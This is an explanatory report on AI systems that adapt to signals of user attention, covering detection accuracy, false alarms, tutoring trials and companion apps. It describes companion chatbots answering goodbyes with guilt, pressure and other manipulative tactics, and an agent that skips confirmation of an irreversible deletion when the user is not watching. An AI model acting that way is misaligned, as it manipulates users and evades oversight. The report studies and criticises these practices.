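# Should AI systems be allowed to condition their behavior on signals of user attention?

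## What can an AI system tell about a user's attention, and what can it do with that?

An attention-aware system is software that estimates whether a person is paying attention to it and adjusts its behavior in response. Researchers in human–computer interaction have built such systems for more than two decades, mostly to hold back interruptions or rearrange a display. Conversational AI can also use the estimate to change what it says and how it carries out tasks. A tutoring program can rewrite its explanation when a student's attention drifts. A companion, a chatbot built for a continuing personal relationship, can change its tone when the user's replies grow short. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, often works while its user does something else, and it can proceed differently depending on whether anyone is watching.

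People disagree about whether to let AI systems act on signals of attention because the same ability has such different uses. Software can detect that a student is lost and save them ten wasted minutes, or detect that someone is about to close an app and send a message solely to stop them. These messages can raise engagement (how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent or days returned), and many companies earn more when engagement rises.

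An attention signal is anything a system can observe that suggests whether a person is attending to it. A signal that shows the person means to stop, such as a goodbye or a closing window, is also an exit signal. Behavior is attention-conditioned if it would have been different had the attention signal been different. For example, a chatbot is conditioning on attention if it asks a cheerful question only when replies get shorter, but not if it asks one after every tenth message.

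### Where the signals come from

Attention signals fall into four kinds, and everyday products already use all of them.

| Kind | What the system observes | A product that uses it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Gaze, head pose, pupil size, EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) | Apple's Face ID phones check whether the owner is looking before they dim the screen | The person is listening with their eyes elsewhere |
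| Device | Idle time, which window is in front | Microsoft Teams shows a person as away once the computer goes idle | The person is reading, or working on paper |
| Conversational | Shorter replies, pauses, a goodbye | Amazon's Alexa uses a pause as the cue to answer | The person is typing on a phone, or has a simple question |
| Historical | Days since the last visit, usual hours of use | Duolingo, a language-learning app, reminds learners who have not practiced | The person is on holiday, or has learned enough |

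Academic work on systems that adapt to attention relies heavily on bodily signals. Grundfør (2025), in *Usage of Attention in Adaptation of Intelligent Systems*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviewed 74 such systems. Of these, 45 tracked gaze, 13 used a brain–computer interface, nine used the mouse and four used the keyboard. A text chatbot on a phone ordinarily has no eye tracker or headset, but it does have the conversation, the clock and the account history, which need no extra hardware. Developers can use all these kinds of data as inputs, though the law treats them differently.

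A goodbye is the attention signal a chatbot can read most reliably, because the user has said they intend to leave, whereas the system has to infer what idle time or gaze means. It also comes just before the company loses the user, and some companion apps have responded to it by giving the user a reason to stay.

### What the system can change

A system can respond to a user's attention by changing a message's timing, length, content, or emotional tone, or by choosing whether to act at all. Grundfør sorted the responses of 74 systems into five groups: changes to the interface, the timing of feedback, the level of automation, the difficulty of the task, and feedback through the system's own behavior. Interface and timing changes were the most common. Only five systems adjusted difficulty, which is surprising given that education was the largest field of application. Few of the systems were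 meant to hold people's attention for its own sake. Six aimed to maintain or recapture concentration and three to improve engagement, while eleven aimed to improve performance.

All of these systems work in a loop. The system senses the user, interprets the reading and adapts, which changes what the user does and therefore what the system senses next. A weakness of this loop is that when a flashing icon draws a person's eyes back to the screen, the sensors register recovered attention, whether or not the person had a good reason to look away.

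*Beyond Explicit Instruction*, a 2025 vision paper by Scheuerman, McGarry and colleagues from the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposes a simple way to give a language model information about a user's attention: turning activity logs and eye-tracking data into plain-language summaries and including them in the model's context. In related work, a language model given such summaries of cybersecurity operators' logs identified the operator's current task 88% of the time. Attention is harder to identify than the current task. The paper suggests modest adaptations, with a shorter or later reply when the user is distracted or overworked, and bold type when an important alert is coming and the user is not engaged.

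Designs like these use runtime conditioning, meaning that the signal arrives during use and the model itself stays the same. Unplugging the camera, or deleting the line about attention from the model's instructions, removes the behavior. A developer can instead train a model on attention, using attention or engagement data as the reward that shapes its general behavior, for example by favoring replies after which people kept talking. The resulting tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can appear with every user, including people who have no camera switched on. It is also harder to find. A tester can expose runtime conditioning by changing the signal and comparing the replies, but a model trained on attention may behave the same way whatever signal it receives.

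Data from one sensor can be used both to change a system's behavior at runtime and to train it. In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) studied whether a person's gaze reveals disagreement with an AI's output. They outline three things a system might do when it detects disagreement: offer an alternative answer, ask for quick feedback, or queue the example for retraining. Offering another answer is runtime conditioning, while queuing the example for retraining uses an involuntary eye movement as training data.

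### Zhang's attention-aware language model

*Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) presents a full design for a chatbot that adapts to a user's attention from moment to moment. The paper is a study plan with no results, but it describes the steps concretely.

The user wears an EEG headset and sits in front of a screen-mounted eye tracker. The software keeps the latest five seconds of both recordings, and every second it adds the newest second and drops the oldest. From each five-second window it computes nine or ten numbers. They include how long the eyes rest on one point (a fixation), how widely the gaze spreads, how often the eyes jump (a saccade), the blink rate and the variation in pupil size. The EEG supplies the power of the signal in three frequency bands, which Zhang combines into an engagement index:

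β / (α + θ)

Here β is power in the beta band (13–30 Hz), α in the alpha band (8–12 Hz) and θ in the theta band (4–7 Hz). A small neural network uses all these numbers to assign the window to one of five attention states in under a tenth of a second. The system then uses that state to select a prompt template, a block of instructions that steers the language model's reply.

| Attention state | What the template asks of the model | What happens on screen |
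|---|---|---|
| High attention | Long, technical answers with several steps of reasoning; an offer to "Read More" | A clean view without distractions |
| Stable attention | A steady tone, moderate depth, an occasional easy question | The default view |
| Dropping attention | Short paragraphs, quick questions and answers, humor or an unexpected question | Color highlights |
| Cognitive overload | Brief summaries and step-by-step instructions; a suggestion to take a break | Non-essential elements disappear |
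| Distraction | One clear message at a time; curiosity hooks such as "Did you know?" facts | Pulsing icons and small animations |

Unlike the overload template, the distraction template never suggests a break, and none of the five templates has the model simply wait. If the classifier labels a tired person as distracted rather than overloaded, that person gets a pulsing icon instead of a suggestion to rest.

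To draw that line, Zhang plans to have ten students each do five short tasks, one for each state: reading a technical passage, doing arithmetic at their own pace, copying out a fixed sentence, doing timed arithmetic while memorizing words, and reading while pop-ups and beeps interrupt. Each five-second window is labeled with the state assigned to its task. But eyes move differently when copying a sentence than when reading one, so the network could score well by recognizing the task and learn little about attention. Zhang's safeguards are a pop-up question every 30 to 60 seconds and two raters who correct the labels afterwards. The pop-up asks for a rating from complete distraction to full focus, so students can't use it to report overload.

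Zhang would then test the adaptive chatbot against an ordinary one with twenty students. The measures include task performance, mental workload as reported on a standard questionnaire, and engagement, which Zhang defines partly as time on task and the number of follow-up prompts. A chatbot that merely kept people busy longer would score well on those two parts of engagement.

Zhang expects at least 70% accuracy across the five states. The earlier systems in the plan's literature review were less accurate. One used EEG to sort people into three levels of attention with 57.03% accuracy, where guessing among three equally common levels would give 33%. Another combined EEG with eye tracking to tell inward from outward attention and got just over 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Five seconds is also very little data. *Moment-to-Moment Detection of Internal Thought from Eye Vergence Behaviour*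 (2019) reviews earlier detectors and notes that windows of ten seconds or less may contain too few fixations and saccades to reveal a wandering mind, and that accuracy fell in most studies as the window shrank.

### Looking is not attending

Psychologists distinguish overt attention, which shows in head turns and shifts of gaze, from covert attention, the direction of a person's mental focus. Bulling (2016), in *Pervasive Attentive User Interfaces*, explains that most attention-aware systems measure overt attention because a camera can see it. In 2016, the best methods that used an ordinary camera without calibration for each user missed the true point of gaze by about six degrees, or some six centimeters on a screen at arm's length. Jaiyeola, Wong and colleagues, in *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence*, cite later webcam work with a median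 error of about one degree. More accurate tracking shows more precisely where a person is looking, but it doesn't show whether someone whose eyes are moving down a page is thinking about the text.

Even a long, steady look is ambiguous. Scheuerman and colleagues note that it can mean either strong interest or tunnel vision, in which the person has stopped noticing everything else.

In a narrow enough setting, though, looking away can mean something specific. Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky (2026), in *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras*, had a humanoid robot called Pepper show people pages of text and pictures on its chest-mounted tablet. People tend to look up at the robot's face when they finish a page, so looking away from the screen usually meant they were done, not distracted. The software turned the page once at least roughly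 half of the gaze samples within one second fell on the face. It detected completion with 77.6% accuracy using only the robot's built-in camera. The researchers did not tell participants that their gaze turned the pages, and most participants said they had not consciously used it to control anything. A system can evidently act on an attention signal for a whole session without the person noticing.

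The broadest evidence on the harder question of whether a mind has wandered comes from *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026). Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues ran 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets of EEG, face video, eye tracking and bodily signals from people who were reading, watching lectures or doing attention tasks. No objective marker of mind wandering exists, so all such detectors learn from people's own reports.

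The benchmark's most important result is that a detector can perform much worse on people whose data it wasn't trained on. Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen distracted moment above a randomly chosen attentive one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. On one EEG dataset, the original team had reached 87.6% with a model trained on data from the same people it was tested on. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested on new people, the best result was 59.1%.

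Other recent work shows the same gap. Zeng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Specific Analysis of Self-Initiated Attention Shifts from EEG*, recorded 15 adults with 64 electrodes to test whether brain activity before a shift of attention reveals if the person chose to shift or was following an instruction. Models fitted to one person achieved an AUC of 0.96, but performance across people was at chance. The 0.96 should be treated with some caution because the most useful frequencies are those that muscle and eye movements contaminate. Telling a chosen shift from an instructed one is also different from detecting distraction. Selim and colleagues used gaze to detect disagreement in a study of 30 people. Personal models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on agreement and disagreement) of 0.684, compared with 0.570 for a general model and 0.5 for guessing.

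Calibrating a detector to each user improves it, sometimes greatly. It also makes the detector more intrusive, because the system has to record each user and collect labels from them before it works.

Adding sensors is less certain to help than Zhang's design assumes. Selim and colleagues got no improvement over gaze alone when they added face video. On the one dataset in the benchmark that combined video, gaze and bodily signals, Bodonhelyi and colleagues got worse results with all three than with video alone, although the team that collected the data had found the combination best. The benchmark also raises a problem with timing. On a set of webcam recordings made at home, the AUC rose from 55.5% to 66.7% when the models used the seconds after people had answered a question about their attention, when they may already have been returning to the task. Part of that gain may come from the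 movement of answering, but a system that mainly detects recovery would interrupt people who no longer need it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Accuracy figures flatter detectors when the thing they look for is uncommon. Suppose a person is distracted 20% of the time, and a detector catches 70% of distracted minutes while wrongly flagging 20% of attentive ones. In 1,000 minutes there are 200 distracted minutes, and the detector catches 140 of them. There are also 800 attentive minutes, of which it flags 160. The share of alarms that are right is

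140 / (140 + 160) ≈ 47%

and more than half of the alarms go off while the person is paying attention. These numbers are invented, but not unkind to the technology. Bodonhelyi and colleagues cite research which puts mind wandering at about 30% of study time, and at that rate the same detector would be right in 60% of its alarms. For someone distracted 10% of the time it would be right in 28%. To make nine alarms in ten correct for the original person, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrongly flagged attentive minutes from 20% to below 2%.

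Real detectors can do worse than the hypothetical one. On two datasets of people reading or listening at home in front of a webcam, about 37% of the alarms from the benchmark's best models were correct. In one of these datasets, people were distracted in about 38% of the samples, so the alarms were no more accurate than random ones.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If the system only waits a little longer before it speaks, a false alarm does almost no harm. If it uses a curiosity hook, then in the worked example it breaks an attentive person's concentration 160 times in under 17 hours. Any measured benefit of adapting to attention has to be weighed against these interruptions.

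### People whom the detectors misread

Some people direct their attention in ways that look like inattention. In *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 16 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) during video lectures, then reviewed the lectures with them and asked about their experience. A fixed stare often meant that the person had "checked out", but it could also be a way of concentrating. One man looked at a blank part of the screen because the slide was too busy and he wanted to listen. Another spent half his viewing time looking at the speaker to avoid a slide crammed with text. Scattered glances, which earlier research treats as a sign of disengagement, were sometimes a deliberate reset. Seven participants let their minds wander on purpose through dull stretches while listening for a change in the speaker's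 words. All 16 said they did something else during lectures, such as taking notes or coloring, to help them keep paying attention.

The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how much more often a detector would misjudge people with ADHD than other people. It does show that the same gaze pattern can accompany either concentration or distraction. A system that played an animation whenever a user's gaze wandered would interfere with people who look around to help themselves concentrate.

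Developers have done little to find out how often this happens. According to Hutt and Mills (2023), work on gaze-based support for learners has dealt almost exclusively with neurotypical students, those without conditions such as ADHD, autism or dyslexia. Even the 2026 benchmark left neurodivergent participants out of two eye-tracking datasets to keep its comparisons clean, so its accuracy figures for those datasets do not cover them. Jaiyeola and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that autistic people often look at faces and make eye contact differently. A rule like Pepper's, which waits for a look at the face, would probably serve some of them badly.

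A system also can't easily tell on its own whose gaze it should interpret differently. Jaiyeola and colleagues collected webcam gaze data from 354 people reading a text online, including 75 with ADHD and 67 who were autistic, and trained models to distinguish neurodivergent from neurotypical readers. The AUC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and ranged from 0.53 to 0.61 for particular diagnoses. For now, the realistic way to learn that someone's wandering gaze means concentration is to let that person say so, though some will not want to disclose a diagnosis to a chatbot.

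### Thirty seconds of looking away

These difficulties all arise when a person turns away from the screen for thirty seconds. The camera records the back of a head, the keyboard is idle and no message arrives. Zhang's software would divide the thirty seconds into 26 overlapping windows, but it discards samples in which the eye tracker finds no valid gaze, so its output would depend mostly on the single-channel EEG headset planned for the user trial. Pepper's backup timer would have turned the page after ten seconds without waiting for an estimate of attention.

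Suppose an AI tutor and a student are halfway through an algebra problem. The student may be working it out on paper, stuck or distracted. The tutor can stay silent, offer a hint, simplify the next step or flash something on the screen.

When someone stops replying to a companion chatbot late in the evening, they may be reading a text from a friend or falling asleep. The chatbot can wait for their next message, or it can ask a question or write that it misses them, and changing its emotional tone costs the company nothing.

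An agent clearing out a user's mailbox is in the most ordinary of the three situations, because people delegate such work so that they don't have to watch it. When the user looks away, the agent can carry on as before. It can also stop and wait before a step that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a folder. Or it can go ahead with a deletion that it would have asked about if the user had been watching.

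## When does adapting to attention help the user?

Software that adapts to attention helps people when it brings them closer to something they wanted, such as finishing a report with fewer mistakes or remembering a lesson three weeks later. Early researchers had this aim. Roda and Thomas (2006), in *Attention aware systems*, imagine a student called Ann whose computer reasons about her goals while she does her homework. It notifies her that her teacher has changed the venue of the next class, and it holds back two emails about a bookshop's special offer.

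Many experiments measure things that are easier to observe than benefit to the user, such as whether people looked back at the screen or clicked on a message. Both can increase without the user gaining anything. The clearest evidence of benefit comes from research on when software should avoid interrupting people.

### Interrupting at a better moment

An alert is worth sending only if it helps the user more than the interruption harms them. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a Microsoft Research paper from 1999, presents this idea as a calculation that a computer can run whenever an email arrives.

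The software can't be sure what the user is doing, so it gives a probability to each possible state F, such as focused writing, browsing or a meeting. Its evidence E includes the calendar, keyboard activity and sounds in the office. It then averages the cost C of interrupting across those states:

expected cost of the alert = Σ C(F) × p(F | E)

The benefit depends on how fast the message loses value while it sits unread, which the paper calls its criticality. If that rate is constant, the benefit of an alert is

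value of the alert = criticality × expected time until the user would have checked anyway

and the software sends the alert when the value exceeds the cost. Suppose a message loses 0.1 points of value a minute and the user will next check email in 30 minutes. An alert now is worth 3 points. Let interrupting focused writing cost 5 points and interrupting browsing cost 1. If the software is 70% sure that the user is writing and otherwise assumes browsing, the expected cost is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 points, so it waits. If the user then switches windows and the probability of writing drops to 40%, the cost falls to 2.6 points and the alert goes out.

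Every quantity in this calculation is a gain or loss to the user. A chatbot's note that it misses someone is no less useful an hour later, so its criticality is zero and the rule would never interrupt anyone for it. The result depends on who sets the values. A company could count its own lost visits as a loss from delay and use the same arithmetic to justify constant alerts. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* took the values from users instead. The software occasionally asked people how interruptible they felt and learned from their answers to predict how disruptive an interruption would be.

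In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) tested how much the timing of interruptions matters. Each of the 50 participants did 18 short tasks, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. Twelve extra tasks popped up, in which they chose a headline for a news summary or decided on a stock trade. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the extra tasks appeared about halfway through a short task. The other half got them between short tasks, so both groups did the same amount of work.

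| Measure | Extras between tasks | Extras in the middle of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per ten tasks | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Annoyance at receiving the extras (scale of 1 to 25) | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 6.3 | 11.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, badly timed interruptions also made people 3% to 27% slower. That range compares interrupted with uninterrupted tasks within the group that was interrupted mid-task. The two groups did not differ detectably in how long they took on the main tasks. The case for better timing therefore rests more on errors and stress than on speed.

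Oddly, people in the interrupted group made about as many mistakes on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption hold some of their attention in reserve. If so, users benefit fully only once they trust the software enough to stop reserving attention for the next alert, and a system that still occasionally interrupts at the wrong moment may lose much of the gain.

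The experiment also made good timing easy because participants clicked a link when they finished each task, which people don't do in ordinary work. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey describe software that looks for breakpoints, or natural boundaries in a person's computer activity. For a programmer, a coarse breakpoint might be leaving the code to put on music, and a fine one might be moving from editing to compiling. The software can hold an alert until it detects a breakpoint of the requested size.

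In Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments, a person triggered each alert by hand, so it was unclear whether a program could pick the moments as well. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that their statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well, though they were worse than expected at telling the types apart. Alerts scheduled at breakpoints caused less frustration than immediate ones, and people reacted to them faster. Delaying alerts also seems to suit people better than turning them off. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey cite research in which users preferred to keep their notifications, despite the interruptions, rather than turn them off and have to check for news themselves.

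Attention signals may also help reduce interruptions from colleagues. In *Reducing Interruptions at Work*, Züger, Corley and colleagues tested a small desk light that software turned green for available or red for busy, based on a person's mouse and keyboard activity. They installed it for 449 employees of a multinational company in 12 countries. Among 36 people with usable logs, interruptions fell from 4.1 a day before installation to 2.2 a day in the second week. The study had no control group, so part of the drop may reflect novelty, or teams having just heard that interruptions are harmful. Still, the researchers measured an outcome that workers cared about. Of 183 people who answered a survey after at least four weeks, 58.5% felt more productive and 20.1% did not. People could also override the light, and sometimes needed to. One complained that it was mostly green during debugging,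 when interruptions were very disruptive.

Yahoo! JAPAN has used similar timing methods in its Android app. Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda (2019), in *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones*, tested well-timed notifications on 382,518 of the app's users for 28 days. Click rates rose by up to 60.7%, and the company then enabled the system for all the app's users. This is by far the largest trial of attention-based timing described here, but it is weak evidence that users benefited, because click rates don't show why people clicked. They may have clicked more because the news arrived when they had time for it, or because the software caught them between tasks, when they were easiest to distract.

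### Tutors that respond to a wandering mind

An alert system can help by delaying an alert, but a software tutor that detects a student's attention drifting usually has to intervene. The researcher Sidney D'Mello and colleagues have been testing such tutors for more than a decade.

In *Gaze tutor* (2012), 48 students learned biology from an animated tutor, using both a version that reacted to their gaze and one that did not. When the eye tracker found no valid gaze for five seconds, the reactive tutor said something like "I'm over here, you know." These remarks drew students' eyes back to the important parts of the screen. Students also learned more from the reactive version, but only on questions that required deep reasoning. The effect on overall learning depended on their scholastic aptitude, and their motivation and self-reported engagement hardly changed. The gain on reasoning questions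 matters most for the student, since a remark can redirect their gaze without teaching them anything.

Five seconds without a gaze reading is a crude definition of inattention, because it flags students who close their eyes to listen and misses those who zone out while facing the screen. D'Mello's later systems used finer patterns, such as how long the eyes rest on each point.

D'Mello, Mills and colleagues applied this approach to reading in *Zone out no more*. When a reader's gaze suggested mind wandering, the program asked a multiple-choice question about the page, and anyone who answered wrongly could reread it. Compared with a control condition, this recovered some of the comprehension lost to mind wandering. A later version asked readers to explain the passage in their own words. Those readers understood no more than a control group immediately afterwards, but they remembered more a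 week later. A question is a good response to an uncertain signal because the answer shows whether the reader missed anything, and a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the reader's time.

These reading studies took place in laboratories with eye trackers that cost thousands of dollars. In *Breaking out of the Lab*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues worked in high-school classrooms with trackers that cost about $100. The students used Guru, a biology tutor that talks with them through an animated character. Every second, a model used the previous 30 seconds of eye movements to estimate the probability that the student's mind was wandering. The higher the estimate, the more likely Guru was to repeat its last point or ask a question about it, sometimes using the student's name.

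The researchers knew the detector was only moderately accurate, so they designed responses that would do little harm if it was wrong. Guru never stepped in while a student was typing or within 90 seconds of the last intervention. When early testers found some of the interventions abrupt, the team reworded them and added a pause beforehand.

In the first classroom study, with 103 students, the estimated probability of mind wandering fell from 0.60 in the ten seconds before an intervention to 0.10 in the ten seconds after. This drop is weak evidence that the interventions worked, because the same detector that triggered them also measured their effect. Guru usually intervened when the estimate was high, and a noisy estimate tends to fall after a peak even without an intervention. A question on the screen also changes how the eyes move, whether or not the student is paying attention again. The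 detector's estimates correlated only modestly with students' own reports of mind wandering (0.28), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

The second study had a much better design. Hutt and colleagues randomly assigned 184 students to one of three versions of Guru:

- 107 students got interventions when the detector suggested that they were drifting.
- 41 got the same kinds of intervention at moments unrelated to their own attention.
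- 36 got none.

The students with randomly timed interventions are an especially useful comparison because they should also benefit if repeating a point helps everyone. Any extra gain in the detector group must therefore come from the timing. The main test of learning measured lasting recall, which matters to students. Three weeks after the lessons, they filled in the missing parts of a summary from memory.

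The detector version reduced mind wandering compared with both alternatives. It improved memory after three weeks only for students who began with little knowledge of the topic and whose minds wandered occasionally but not excessively. The reported memory benefit did not extend to students whose minds wandered most, who might seem to need the help most.

Even this narrower result is less certain than one would expect from random assignment. In nearly half of the sessions with the detector, Guru never intervened. The researchers left these sessions out of the main comparison and divided the rest into those with one intervention and those with several. Students who triggered exactly one intervention may differ from the average student in a control group, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the result. The study gives fairly good reason to think well-timed help can improve learning,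 but much less reason to expect it to do so for a whole class.

Hutt and colleagues also describe AttentiveReview, a system that helped learners by saving them time. It used a phone's camera to track a learner's heart rate during video lectures, estimated which lecture they had found hardest, and chose that one for review. In a study of 32 people, learners who reviewed only the chosen lecture improved about as much as those who reviewed everything, with 66.7% less review time. The system responded to difficulty more than to attention, and a study this small could miss a moderate difference in learning. Still, a company that judged the two versions by time spent in the app would have chosen the full review.

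Researchers prepared the gaze-reactive tutors' phrases and exercises in advance, so they could check and soften the wording before students saw it. A tutor built on a language model could write a response to fit the student's exact confusion. It could also make a false alarm more disruptive, for example by changing the subject or simplifying an explanation that the student was following. Zhang's planned trial of an attention-aware chatbot would begin to test these possibilities.

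### Prompts for health and warnings for drivers

A just-in-time intervention is a prompt that software sends when a person could use help and is able to act on it. A suggestion to go for a walk is useless during a meeting but might work twenty minutes later. Designers of health apps use these prompts for habits that people want to change but forget about during the day, such as sitting too long.

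*Modeling Opportune Moments for Transitions and Breaks at Work* (2020) models how each office worker's mood and productivity vary together, and uses this to suggest when to take a break or change tasks. In use, the models identified good moments for changing tasks with 85.7% accuracy and good moments for breaks with 77% accuracy. Participants liked the reminders, used them to restore their energy and thought more about how they worked. Modeling mood as well as productivity matters because software that optimized only for productivity might rarely suggest a break.

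A change in a person's health or work is better evidence that a prompt helped than their approval of it. A stronger trial would randomize whether the software sends a prompt at each suitable moment, then compare what people do over the next half hour with and without a prompt. Running the trial for several weeks would also show whether people start to ignore the prompts.

In a car, a system may have to interrupt immediately. Driver-monitoring systems track the driver's eyes and head with a camera and sound a warning when the driver looks away from the road for too long. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 83 meters during a three-second glance at a phone. Looking away from the road is dangerous whatever the driver has in mind, though the camera can miss someone who is daydreaming while looking at the road.

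The driver almost always wants what the system is designed to do, and the carmaker earns nothing by making the trip longer. A single false alarm is only a needless beep, but drivers who hear many may stop listening or turn the system off. Evaluations should measure whether the system reduces crashes and near misses. Getting drivers to look back at the road quickly is only a step towards that, and a warning light on the dashboard could give them one more thing to look at.

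### Eye contact with an avatar

Companions and tutors increasingly have faces that can react to a user's gaze. Drewes, Dinc and Alt (2026), in *Investigating Mutual Gaze in Real-Time LLM-Driven Avatar Interaction on 2D Screens*, had 17 people answer general-knowledge questions from an animated quizmaster that ran on a language model. Each person spoke with two versions, one of which moved its eyes without regard to the user. The other met the user's gaze after about a third of a second, held it for a few seconds and then glanced away, as people tend to do in conversation.

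The participants knew that an eye tracker was recording them, but the researchers did not tell them that the avatar's gaze would change. Several noticed no difference between the versions, but with the reactive avatar, people broke eye contact more often and for shorter periods, and the share of time they spent looking at the avatar fell from 52% to 46%.

Time in mutual gaze rose from 3% to 31% with the reactive avatar, but most of this increase came from the avatar's programming. The reactive version looked at the user 55% of the time, compared with 8% for the other version. If the user and the reactive avatar had each looked at the other independently, their eyes would still have met about 25% of the time. The design also can't separate the effect of responding to a person's gaze from the effect of looking at them more. A third version that looked at users as often as the reactive one,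 but at unrelated moments, would have separated the two.

Nobody has shown that more eye contact got these users anything they wanted, so it can't yet be counted as a benefit. They rated the reactive avatar slightly higher on naturalness and overall satisfaction and slightly lower on how well the conversation worked, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Eight people preferred the reactive avatar, six preferred the other and three had no preference. The study did not test whether people understood more, felt less lonely or made better decisions. Eye contact can also create a sense of closeness, which might comfort people or make it harder for them to leave. Drewes and colleagues warn that gaze can influence people's sense of connection without their noticing, and they urge developers to be open about using it.

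### The cost of being watched

To adapt to attention, software has to observe the person, and some people mind this even when the system helps them. In the survey about the desk light, 14% agreed that it could make them feel exposed, although it had no camera and used only computer activity, calendar entries and login status. A yellow light meant that the person was away, and one worker worried about how colleagues would interpret it: "are they thinking that I'm not working?" The same worker described seeing the light turn yellow and then finding something to do. Because the light measured typing and clicking, it could lead people to look busy instead of thinking on paper.

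The tutoring trials provide little evidence about whether being recorded makes students anxious or distracted. Hutt and colleagues did not want students to feel watched, and they deleted students' names from the software after each session. But in their second study, the eye tracker recorded all three groups, including the students who got no interventions. Any anxiety or distraction from being recorded would have affected every group alike, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it. Measuring that harm would require a fourth group with no eye tracker.

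Some schools use pupils' webcams to score their attention and pass the scores to a teacher. A mistaken low score may lead to a reprimand or a reputation for laziness, which is worse than hearing a sentence about diffusion twice, as a student did when Guru was wrong. If the scores depend on facing the screen, they also penalize pupils who look away to concentrate.

Pupils also have little power to refuse monitoring, which is one reason to set stricter rules for schools than for a tutor that an adult has chosen to use. European Union law already bans some emotion-inference systems in schools. The classroom trials don't justify giving teachers a dashboard of attention scores, because they tested whether a tutor could help a student by responding privately in the moment. A dashboard would need its own evidence that pupils learn more with it.

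## Do AI companions use signs of leaving to keep people talking, and does it work?

Several popular companion apps often answer a goodbye with an attempt to delay it. In experiments, these replies keep people in the conversation, usually for another minute or so. Researchers know much less about whether the replies change how much people use a companion over months, or whether the extra use harms anyone.

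### Choosing the moment

People who design persuasive technology, meaning software intended to change what its users do, have long treated timing as a large part of the job. In 2007 the behavior scientist BJ Fogg put the idea into a formula:

B = MAP

In this model, people do something (B) when they want to (M), are able to (A) and get a prompt (P), all at the same time. For example, a well-timed reminder to go running fails with someone who hates running. Designers use the letters as a checklist, and nobody measures and multiplies them.

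An attention signal gives software evidence about a user's motivation and ability at that moment. Someone who types a goodbye can easily keep chatting, since the app is open and they are already typing, but they no longer have the motivation. A reply that makes them curious or guilty both prompts them to continue and gives them a new motive to do so.

*When Attention is not Scarce* (Pielot, Dingler and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a phone can detect boredom, another signal that a system could also respond to. For two weeks, 54 people ran an app that logged their phone use and asked them, 4,398 times in all, whether they felt bored. A model trained on these records reached an AUC of about 75% at identifying moments when people were more bored than usual for them, and about 83% at identifying moments when they clearly agreed that they were bored. The model did not need a camera, and its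 useful clues included the time since the last call or text, the time since the phone was last unlocked, and the time of day.

In a second study, 16 new people installed a version that used the model to time its notifications. Each notification suggested an article on BuzzFeed, a site of short, entertaining pieces, and about half were sent when the model predicted that the person was bored. The median participant opened 20.5% of the suggestions sent at those times and 8% of the others. The share that led someone to keep BuzzFeed open for at least 30 seconds was 15% when the model predicted boredom and 4% otherwise. Part of this gap may have little to do with boredom, because the model uses heavy phone use as one sign of boredom, and people probably tap on more things when they are already using their phones.

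Pielot and colleagues also proposed gentler uses, such as pointing a bored person to an article they had saved for later or encouraging them to use the time to think. A notification about an article may please someone waiting for a train but will not please someone who has just decided to put the phone away, and their phone logs may be identical.

An attention-capture pattern is a design that makes people spend more time on a product, or return to it more often, against their will. It is one kind of dark pattern, an interface design that manipulates users, such as one that hides the button for canceling a subscription. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, link the spread of attention-capture patterns to business models that depend on advertising. A goodbye shows what a person wants far more clearly than phone logs do, so researchers can learn a lot from how AI companions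 respond to one.

### How the apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measures how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window. The researchers searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a recent wellness companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from the team's earlier study of loneliness.

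Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% among the most engaged users. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that more engaged users are more likely to say they are leaving. Conversation length alone must explain some of the increase, because the researchers searched every message and longer conversations have more messages that could match. None of the three collections came from a large commercial companion app, so the rate on those apps could be quite different.

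The team then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "It's time for me to head out", and recorded the app's reply. In the abstract, they describe the 1,200 results as real farewells, although no person was trying to leave and only the apps' replies were real.

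Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, with almost perfect agreement. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies). It also implied that leaving would hurt it (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described holding the user back (13%) or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic.

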